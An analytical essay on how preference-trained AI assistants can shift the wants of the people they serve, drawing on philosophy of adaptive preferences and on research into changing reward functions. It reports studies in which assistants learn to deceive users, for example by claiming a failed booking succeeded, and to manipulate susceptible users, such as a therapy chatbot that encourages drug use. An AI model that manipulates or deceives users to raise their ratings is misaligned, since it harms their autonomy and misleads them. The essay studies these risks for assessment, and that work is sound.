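# Adaptive Preferences and User Autonomy in AI Assistants That Optimise for Preferences

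## How an assistant can change the wants it serves

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person's circumstances have shaped. People come to want what they can get, or stop wanting what they cannot. Philosophers and economists have debated such preferences for decades, often with poverty or oppression in mind, and AI assistants are now a different kind of case. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that a user talks to in ordinary language, and that plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. They thought people might use such assistants to make long-term plans or choose life goals, and that the assistants could influence who their users want to become. Developers train assistants to do what people want. If an assistant also changes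 what people want, then doing what they want is less reassuring than it sounds, and whoever builds or judges the assistant has to ask whether its users are still free to change their minds about how to live.

### Preferences and the good life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", which differs from saying that X is better than Y for everyone.

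Different ways of finding out what somebody prefers can give different answers. Suppose a man tells his friends that he wants to cook at home, but orders takeaway on four weeknights out of five. Cooking is his *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want, whether by instruction, by rating or in answer to a question. Takeaway is his *revealed preference*, the economists' term for a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. His *idealised preference* is what he would want under better conditions, which the philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the encyclopedia, describes as thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". If the man knew what he spends on takeaway in a month, and thought about it on a Sunday morning instead of at eight in the evening with an empty fridge, he might or might not settle on cooking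 twice a week. Nobody can observe an idealised preference, and according to the encyclopedia there seems to be no easy way to work one out from a person's actual preferences.

On the simplest definition of revealed preference, choosing X shows that a person finds X at least as good as Y only if they could have chosen Y instead. If someone has never had the chance to buy bread, the fact that they haven't bought any doesn't show whether they want it.

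Preferences change all the time, and usually nobody minds. Children copy their parents, adults form habits, and people who drink a lot of wine get pickier about it. But some changes affect a person's *conception of the good*, which is their view of what makes their life worth living, including their aims, attachments and convictions. A nurse might believe that a good life means looking after people, living near her parents and keeping the faith they raised her in. She could switch from tea to coffee without changing that view, but if she lost her faith, many of her smaller preferences would change too.

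*Freedom to revise* is the capacity and the real opportunity to examine and change one's conception of the good. If the nurse begins to doubt her faith, she needs the capacity to think the doubt through. She also needs the opportunity, which means knowing some people who live differently and having enough time and safety to try living as they do. Even if no one forbids her anything, a person can have the capacity but lack the opportunity because she never encounters an alternative.

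The last basic idea is *autonomy*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as governing oneself by reasons and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting outside forces. Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom, which concerns only whether people can act on their desires. Suppose a woman resigns because a colleague who wants her job has fed her false rumours of layoffs. She was free to stay, but the colleague planted her motive for leaving. Theories of autonomy commonly require competence (clear thinking, self-control, no systematic self-deception) and authenticity, which often means being able to reflect on a desire and endorse it. Some philosophers also consider how the person came to have the desire, since someone under manipulation may endorse exactly what the manipulator wants.

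### How assistants come to optimise preferences

*Preference optimisation* means training or adjusting an assistant so that its behaviour scores higher on a measure of users' preferences. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, for which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a three-step recipe.

Developers begin with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Training such a model on examples of questions with good answers teaches it to reply to what people ask.

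Next, people see two answers at a time and say which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that pairwise comparisons help with the inconsistency of people's scores, and that asking a human about every answer would cost too much. So developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts people's judgements by scoring any answer. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

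In the optimisation step, the assistant produces a batch of answers to each practice request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons. Strictly, the assistant gets better at earning high *predicted* ratings, and Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. A rater comparing two replies can't know which one the user would be glad of a year later.

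By 2026, preference training is only one part of how developers train an assistant. Lambert describes it alongside other methods, notably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Developers also write principles for the assistant's conduct, in documents called model specifications or constitutions, and generate training examples from them. Language models, rather than people, can supply some of the preferences, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Still, Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback remains central. A developer can therefore include a principle about respecting users' independence in one part of the training while another part rewards whatever raters like.

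None of this yet tailors the assistant to a particular user, because the people who compared the answers are mostly strangers to the person who will use it. The assistant adapts to individual users through memory. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes personalisation as a continuous process in which each interaction lets the assistant update its model of the user from the preferences the user states or reveals. The assistant acts on the updated model, and the user's reaction becomes the next piece of data.

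That loop can drift without anyone wanting it to. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for aligning AI agents with the people who use them, gives a small example. A company's payment account is unavailable, so an employee tells her assistant to use her personal card, just this once, and plans to claim the money back. The next time, the assistant proposes the personal card again, and she accepts because it is convenient. After a few more payments she is routinely lending her employer money, and the record shows that she approved it every time. Her approvals reinforce the default without showing that it still suits her.

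In the card example, perhaps only a habit changed, but habits tend to become wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that systems that learn people's preferences, such as online recommender systems, often change people's behaviour, which then changes their preferences as a side effect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI systems generally, and other researchers have built formal models of preferences that change in this way. This effect can be called *influence*, meaning a difference between how a user's preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed without it.

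### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and leaves, saying they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) used the fable to introduce the term "adaptive preferences". Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition defines one as "a desire that has adapted to what is available", and adds that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox ends up with a false belief about the grapes. If he had just stopped wanting them, he would have a true adaptive preference and would be making no mistake.

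Elster was arguing against a kind of utilitarianism that judges a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure the fox loses nothing when he goes without grapes, since he does not want any. But he thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he will not get them, so Elster replies that it is hard to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. Holton spells out a further difficulty. If the fox's wants would adapt to anything at all, then whatever we do will satisfy him, and the instruction to satisfy his wants gives us no basis for choosing one action over another.

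Elster thinks it matters that the fox's desires change without his awareness. Stoics and Buddhists also try to bring their desires into line with the world, but they do so deliberately. Elster calls this *character planning*, and on Holton's reading it can be perfectly rational. Philosophers disagree about whether its origin alone can make an adaptive preference defective, and they have proposed several tests for telling bad adaptive preferences from harmless ones.

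The familiar cases are grimmer than the fable. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who, after a life of misfortune with few opportunities and little hope, reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate would. They may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. In such cases the person adapts to hard circumstances, which stay the same whatever the person feels. An outsider can usually identify what is missing, such as food, schooling or the right to leave the house.

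A personalised assistant adapts to its user's preferences, and the user then gets used to what it offers. If it narrows her options, it does so because she seemed to like the narrower range. An outsider may notice nothing missing, and she may feel no frustration. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that adaptation is an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The fox fits this account because it saw the grapes and jumped for them. The comparison is less exact for a user whose assistant removes options without her noticing. She does not feel the pain of wanting them, so relief from that pain cannot explain any change in what she wants.

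### Nadia's year

Nadia, an invented user and keen amateur cellist, tells her assistant in January to keep her evenings easy. The assistant remembers this and handles her messages and calendar accordingly. By December she no longer wants to play the cello, and her average rating of the assistant has risen from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. There are three versions of what happened in between.

In version A, Nadia injured herself and decided to give up the cello. She asked the assistant to help her, and it did. This is character planning with an assistant's help, because she knowingly set out to change what she wanted.

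In version B, other players kept inviting Nadia to rehearsals. The assistant learned that declining the invitations raised the ratings she gave, so it kept declining them, and she never saw them. This could happen even if neither the assistant nor anyone at the company behind it meant to keep her away from the cello, because evenings without rehearsals earned better ratings.

In version C, the same kind of invitations came, and Nadia saw every one. She refused each for reasons she can state.

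The January instruction and the rise of 0.9 points are identical in all three versions. Nadia's stated preference is also the same, because she gives the same answer each time if somebody asks her in December whether she would like to play. Her revealed preference differs between B and C, even though she attends no rehearsals in either, because she turned rehearsals down only in C. She never had the choice in B, so her empty evenings there are evidence of what the assistant did with her messages.

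Nadia's ratings can rise because the assistant has become better at giving her what she wanted all along, or because her wants have moved towards what it was already giving her. Both changes look the same on a five-point scale, and a developer who trains the next assistant on her ratings will reinforce the conduct in version B as much as the conduct in version C. Franklin (2022) described the general problem in a set of slides on adaptive systems: once a system has influenced its users over time, it is impossible to tell good service from a change in the users' preferences that makes the service look good. This is true for a developer who has kept only the satisfaction scores, but other records would distinguish the three versions. A log of the invitations, with a note of who answered them, would separate B from C, and Nadia's own request for help would identify A.

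## Establish which preferences the assistant optimises

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the instruction "do what the user prefers" doesn't specify which preference to follow when a user's preferences at different times conflict.

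Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well, but the developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she goes back to eating burgers, and she is truly happy with the result. When she first asked for help, she would have been horrified by this outcome. The developer can still accurately say that the assistant optimises its user's preferences. Anyone assessing the assistant therefore has to find out whose preferences its training rewards it for satisfying, and at what point in time.

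### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, a reward function gives that action a number, and the world moves to a new state. The developer wants a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. The reward function stays fixed throughout, which assumes that the user's preferences never change.

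Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates things: preferences, beliefs, emotions.
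- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T is the transition function, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). It gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and what the assistant does now.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to the assistant's taking action aₜ in state sₜ and bringing about sₜ₊₁.

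Most of the trouble comes from T, because the assistant's action helps determine the next θ. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by finding Alice a better restaurant or by changing her mind.

A person's cognitive state includes more than their preferences. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about their evaluations at a given moment. By that definition, someone who declines food because they have just eaten may have acquired a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or a corrected factual mistake as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that existing methods can separate these from preferences. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a developer's measure of "preference change" tracks changes in anyone's conception of the good.

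A policy is optimal with respect to a given θ if it has the highest expected total reward when that θ is used to score every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If one policy is optimal for all of them, the assistant can follow it. Alice's case is ambiguous because the policy that suits her first state is wrong for her second. Treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single large reward function that takes it into account doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide whether to score the burger by Alice's earlier or later preferences.

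To compare the person with how they would have developed without the assistant, the framework supplies an *inaction policy*, π_noop, which takes a "no operation" action at every step. Under that policy the person's cognitive states follow some sequence, or a range of possible sequences with different probabilities, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. Any policy π that produces different probabilities influences the person:

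P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The influence can be welcome, since people use educational software and therapy chatbots to change themselves.

The weak point is deciding what "doing nothing" means. For Nadia's assistant, it would presumably mean leaving the invitations in her inbox. But a news recommender has to recommend something. When Carroll and colleagues model one, they count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

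### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. His AI system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which preserves his dislike or restores it if he has lost it. The scores he gives these actions depend on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time. The paper's main text gives the scores for showing the content. The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix, which describes a second example as mathematically identical to this one.

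| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he recovers. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

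Now suppose the developer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step and adds up the scores. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10 per step, for a total of 10H. Showing the content every time scores −100 at the first step, while Bob still hates it, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, showing the content scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. At any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to change Bob's preferences immediately and keep them changed.

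Even if the numbers are right, we can conclude that Bob is better off, and dismiss the discomfort as prejudice against conspiracy theorists, only if we make two assumptions that philosophers dispute. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of their good at each moment. The second is that 100 points from the original Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the converted Bob. The second is also easy to exploit. If the original Bob knew how the sum worked, he could protect himself by reporting −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond with an even bigger number.

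Carroll and colleagues also construct a case that is harder to defend. A person in cognitive state 1 gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence moves them to state 2, where they score both options higher, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment scores would therefore choose to influence the person, even though in both states they would rather be left alone.

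Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired and won't want it. Plenty of people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. For somebody judging a product, this matters more than the choice of formula, because it means a developer can't settle the question with better optimisation. The developer needs to know something about the change in preferences that isn't in the scores.

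### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. In the table, r(θ, t) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score the person in state θ gives step t. E is the expected value, and Σ is the sum over steps 0 to H − 1.

| Objective | Formula | Rationale | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise E[Σ r(θₜ, t)] | The person living through a moment is the one to judge it. | It pays to make people easier to please, as with Bob. |
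| Final reward | Maximise E[Σ r(θ_H, t)] | People judge best with hindsight. | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving. It converts Bob even at a horizon of one. |
| Initial reward | Maximise E[Σ r(θ₀, t)] | If later preferences don't count, there is no point in changing them. | It can cause lock-in, and can still change people, sometimes for the worse by their own later lights. |
| Natural-shifts reward | Maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t)] | People change anyway, so judge by the preferences they would have come to have without the system. | It gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone, and can still reward bad influence. |
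| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise E[Σ r(θₜ, t)], allowing only policies under which θ evolves as it would under inaction | Rule out influence first, then please the person moment by moment. | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves nothing but inaction. |
| Myopic reward | At each step, maximise E[r(θₜ, t)] | A system that ignores the future can't gain from changing it. | Some influence pays off within one step, and the system is less capable. |
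| Privileged reward | Maximise E[Σ r(θ*, t)] for one chosen θ* | If one set of preferences is the right one, use it. | Somebody has to choose θ*, and pursuing it can move the person away from it. |
| ParetoUD | Find a π that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such π improves on for one θ without a loss for another | Act only where no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. | Where versions of the person disagree, inaction may be the only policy that passes. |

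Idealised preferences fall under privileged reward, as would a list of objective goods if a developer scored the assistant against it. The formula is harmless if θ* is right, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably recover idealised preferences from people's biased feedback.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, short for *Pareto efficiency* and *unambiguous desirability*. Its best case for the condition is Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A system could encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor will be glad of it, and all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits encouraging either career, but it offers no way to choose between them. The paper compares the condition to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is whether people judge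 a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, take this as evidence that caution alone makes alignment trivial without an account of how to evaluate changes of preference. The criticism seems right, and Carroll and colleagues largely concede it. The definition also oddly gives a veto to every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including states that only manipulation could produce. If an unscrupulous assistant could turn Bob into a fanatic, that possible fanatic has the same power to block a policy as Bob himself.

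### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues show two flaws in the argument for initial reward, which sounds the most respectful of the eight. The argument is that if the developer finds out what the user wants, writes it down and has the assistant pursue it, the assistant gains nothing by tampering with what the user wants later.

*Lock-in* means holding a user to earlier preferences that they would otherwise have changed. The term is adapted from a debate about whether advanced AI could freeze the values of whole societies, but here it concerns one person using one system. For example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what Charlie likes to hear and then trains the chatbot to maximise his long-term score by that standard. If he started out endorsing an unhealthy pattern of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage it, even if he would otherwise have questioned it later.

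The lock-in is more active in Bob's case. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. The best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, the best policy is to convert him again, because the score still depends on the preferences recorded at the start. Collecting his preferences again every few months might not help, because he may have been converted back by then and would say he wants more conspiracy theories.

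Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. A human and a robot make onion soup, and doing a job makes the human enjoy it more. Each onion delivered moves the human's liking for onion work halfway to its maximum, and each plate delivered halves it. The human begins by caring only about plates. The robot has a reason to manipulate the human in opposite directions, depending on which of the human's preferences it optimises. If it optimises initial reward, it has a reason to stop the human from ever touching an onion, since a taste for onions would mean fewer plates. If it optimises real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until the human learns to love onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate.

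Initial reward also fails because it can push people away from the preferences it optimises. Consider Derek, an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score his life at −10 per step. An assistant that optimises initial reward would still push him into poetry and then encourage him indefinitely to stay, even though fulfilling his original preference made him lose it.

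One could defend the first push, because Derek knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, so perhaps a loyal assistant ought to help. Carroll and colleagues call the outcome undesirable but admit that this is a value judgement, which readers may reject. Keeping him at it after he wants to stop is much harder to defend, and examples of this form can make him as miserable later on as one likes.

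### Why neither a long nor a short horizon solves it

Converting Bob became worthwhile at a horizon of three steps. The paper's main theorem generalises this result to DR-MDPs with finitely many states, no randomness and two cognitive states, in which one particular action permanently moves the person from the first cognitive state to the second. Suppose that, once the person has changed, some policy earns an average real-time reward per step that is higher, by at least a fixed margin ε, than any policy could earn without changing them. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person.

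The proof works because changing someone loses a finite number of points, while the benefit continues with every step. If the change loses 500 points in total and gains one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 500 steps, or about sixteen months at one conversation a day. A smaller gain per step would also make up for the loss, but would take longer.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who recovers if the system leaves him alone, or to real people, whose changes of mind are neither certain nor always permanent. It also concerns optimal behaviour, which an imperfect training process may never find. But it means that a developer who lengthens the horizon and scores users by their satisfaction at the time should expect a stronger incentive to influence them, unless the developer has a specific reason to think otherwise.

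A short training horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence, but not those that are rewarded immediately. A system trained to optimise over only three steps can't discover a ten-step campaign of persuasion, and it has no reason to give up reward now for a benefit outside that window. But clickbait gets the click immediately and loses trust later, so a system with a horizon of one optimises only for the click. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, apparently with success. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could also let systems learn to encourage addictive patterns of use, which take many steps to build up. In one of their constructed examples, influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested at 5 and at 16 would miss it.

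A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but based each choice on how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, then under idealised conditions it converges on the policy a long-horizon planner would choose. The system's effective horizon is the longest period that any of its metrics covers.

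### Comparing users with what they would have become

The first attempts to turn these ideas into a measurement also came from research on recommender systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still score well on engagement. They proposed that developers predict such changes before releasing a recommender and penalise the ones they have no reason to trust.

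For the prediction, they train a neural network on records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network learns to infer a user's current preferences and how these move, so a developer can simulate the same user under a new recommender. For the penalty, they need some changes to treat as safe. Their main candidate is the *natural preference shift*, the way a user would have changed without interference from the system, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. They then take the items that the new recommender leads the user to choose and value each one twice:

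distance = Σₜ E[value of item t to the user as the recommender has changed them − value of item t to the user after a safe shift]

A large distance means that the user enjoys the recommendations mainly because the recommender has changed the user's preferences. This is close to what an assessor would want to know about Nadia's rising ratings.

In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. By the paper's measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. The penalised version still generated engagement. The method's learned model predicted preferences almost as well as one that had the simulation's true rules, but those rules came from an existing theory of preference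 change, which real users may not follow.

The method also has the same weakness as the natural-shifts objective. If a recommender helps someone discover that she loves Portuguese folk music, her preferences have moved away from their natural shift, and the penalty applies as it would to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious and suggest treating a large distance as a reason to investigate. Applying the idea to an assistant raises another problem, because an assistant that answered at random would be a strange stand-in for having no assistant. Users whose assistant doesn't personalise might make a better comparison, though it would isolate only the effect of personalisation.

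### What training on ratings optimises

Which of the eight objectives an ordinary assistant follows depends partly on what counts as a step. If each fragment of text in a reply is a step, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole reply from the cognitive state they are in at the end of it. It would then be unsurprising if models learned flattery, an authoritative tone or the habit of leaving out awkward information, since all of these influence the rater before they decide. If a whole reply is one step, the same training resembles myopic reward, because it maximises the score of the next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation.

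If users rate each reply and the developer trains the assistant to maximise the total over the conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If users give one rating at the end, it is closer to final reward. A developer who asks users at the outset what they want, then trains the assistant over long simulated conversations to provide it, is optimising something like initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge how much interpretation their mapping involves. It assumes that a person's cognitive state can be inferred from what the system observes, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers the range of people who will use the system. To read standard training as final reward, they must also assume that each rater starts every comparison in the same frame of mind, and they admit to stretching the idea of preference change when they apply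 it to someone reading a single reply. If the assumptions fail, the reward model blends many people's judgements at many moments, which amounts to a privileged objective that nobody chose and whose θ* belongs to nobody. An assessor can use the mapping to decide which incentives to look for, but not to establish that a particular product has them.

The raters in standard training are mostly strangers to the user, so the assistant has an incentive to influence the raters, and this affects the user only to the extent that the same tricks work on both. Some developers now train on feedback from users themselves, which gives the assistant an incentive to influence them directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built from the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to replies. The model uses up to ten turns of the conversation to predict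 whether the latest reply will receive a Love. The developers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and found that it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom give those a Love. It would therefore tend to penalise an assistant for honouring Alice's first request, which was to be refused junk food.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user feedback can do to a language model. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users, played by other language models, in conversations of one or two steps. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The assistant learned to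 say that the booking had gone through. Because it couldn't satisfy the user's preference, it sometimes learned to change that preference instead by casting doubt on the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather at the destination.

In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. With so few susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking case it stopped the lying, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

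These results support the warning about short horizons, but they do not show how often real assistants behave this way. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, the assistant advised users who were considering something harmful, and those who went ahead had a good experience, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to reveal much about longer horizons. Still, the targeting requires only a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour, and most products with millions of users will have one.

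Even an honest rating depends on how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make people's comparisons fit a chosen mathematical model of how judgements turn into choices. Training the raters shifted the preferences they expressed towards that model, and so did rewording the question. The researchers wanted this effect because it makes the data easier to learn from, but it also means that a developer can change what the assistant optimises for by editing the rating form. Kanwal and Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that asking for a preference helps to form it. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. A reaction button pressed seconds after a reply is likely to capture the momentary layer, so it could record that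 Alice enjoyed her burger but not that she had wanted to be someone who didn't order it.

### What to ask the developer

An assessor should ask who rates the assistant (paid raters, other models or the users themselves), when they do so and exactly what question they are asked. The assessor should also ask whether raters could see what the assistant had done, including the emails it sent and the tools that failed. If users' reactions count towards the score, the assessor should ask how much they count and what happens to the score when the assistant refuses something the user had earlier asked it to refuse. The last questions are whether anyone goes back to the same users months later, and which answer is used if the two disagree.

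The question about time horizon has to cover the metrics as well as the training algorithm. A developer may truthfully say that it trains the assistant one reply at a time, yet choose between versions by how many subscribers stay for a year. What is the longest period covered by any training signal or metric that affects the assistant's behaviour? Has the developer tested for influence at several horizons, or only at the one it uses?

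An assistant's memory determines how precisely it can adapt to one person. Williams and colleagues point out that a user could unintentionally teach an assistant harmful behaviour that appears only with that user's profile. The assessor should therefore ask what the assistant stores, whether stored preferences expire, and whether an instruction given in January still governs what it does in December. Average results across all users won't show whether the assistant targets particular users, so the developer should be able to show how it treats users who differ only in what it remembers about them, such as one who seems independent and one who seems easily led.

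How often does the developer retrain the assistant, and do the new data come from people whom the current version has already influenced? Does the developer keep a record of what users wanted before they started using the assistant, and a comparison group whose preferences have developed without the personalised version? If a user changes their mind between rounds of retraining, does the new assistant treat the change as information about what they now want, or as an error to correct?

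## Decide which changes of preference are objectionable

A developer may have good records showing that the assistant changed users' preferences, but most changes of preference are harmless, so an assessor needs a test for picking out the objectionable ones. Philosophers have been proposing such tests since the early 1980s, and they disagree about what to examine. Some look at how a preference came about and others at what the preference is for, while sceptics think that in most of the famous cases nothing is wrong with the preference.

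### Behind the person's back

Elster spends much of *Sour grapes*, his essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), separating adaptive preferences from things that look like them. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Moving him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has only got used to the city, but not if he has learned something. A couple who marry partly to make leaving harder have restricted their options because of what they already want, whereas an adaptive preference results from a restriction that was already there. Elster also sets aside manipulation, in which other people deliberately shape someone's wants, because he thinks adaptation comes from inside the person.

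A man who misses a promotion may decide that his bosses fear his ability. This is wishful thinking, because he has changed his view of the facts. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation, because he has changed his view of its value. Or he may notice that he is frustrated, understand why, and build a life around the free time that the lesser job allows. This is character planning, and he does it because of a desire about his own desires. Adaptation instead comes from a drive to reduce the tension, and Elster describes it as a causal process that takes place "behind my back".

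The results often differ too. Adaptation tends to make people meeker than their situation requires. It usually works by lowering their opinion of what they can't have, whereas character planning usually works by raising their opinion of what they can have. These are only tendencies, though, and Elster concedes that in general one can tell the two apart only by examining how the want arose.

Since that evidence is rarely available, he offers two checks. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity hasn't shaped the want, although some other disreputable mechanism might have. The other check compares the person's rankings before and after a change in their options. Let P₁ stand for "strictly preferred to" under the old options and P₂ for the same under the new ones. For no two things x and y should it be true that

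x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A change of preference is objectionable if it reverses the ranking of two options, but not if a preference becomes indifference or indifference becomes a preference. Elster gives the example of a free man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can no longer choose freedom, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a Stoic's self-mastery.

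Elster suggests this condition "quite tentatively", and he is right to be cautious, because learning also reverses rankings. In January, someone might rank rehearsals above quiet evenings, and by December she might rank them below. She fails the check whether an assistant has worn down her interest in rehearsals or she has discovered that she loves cooking.

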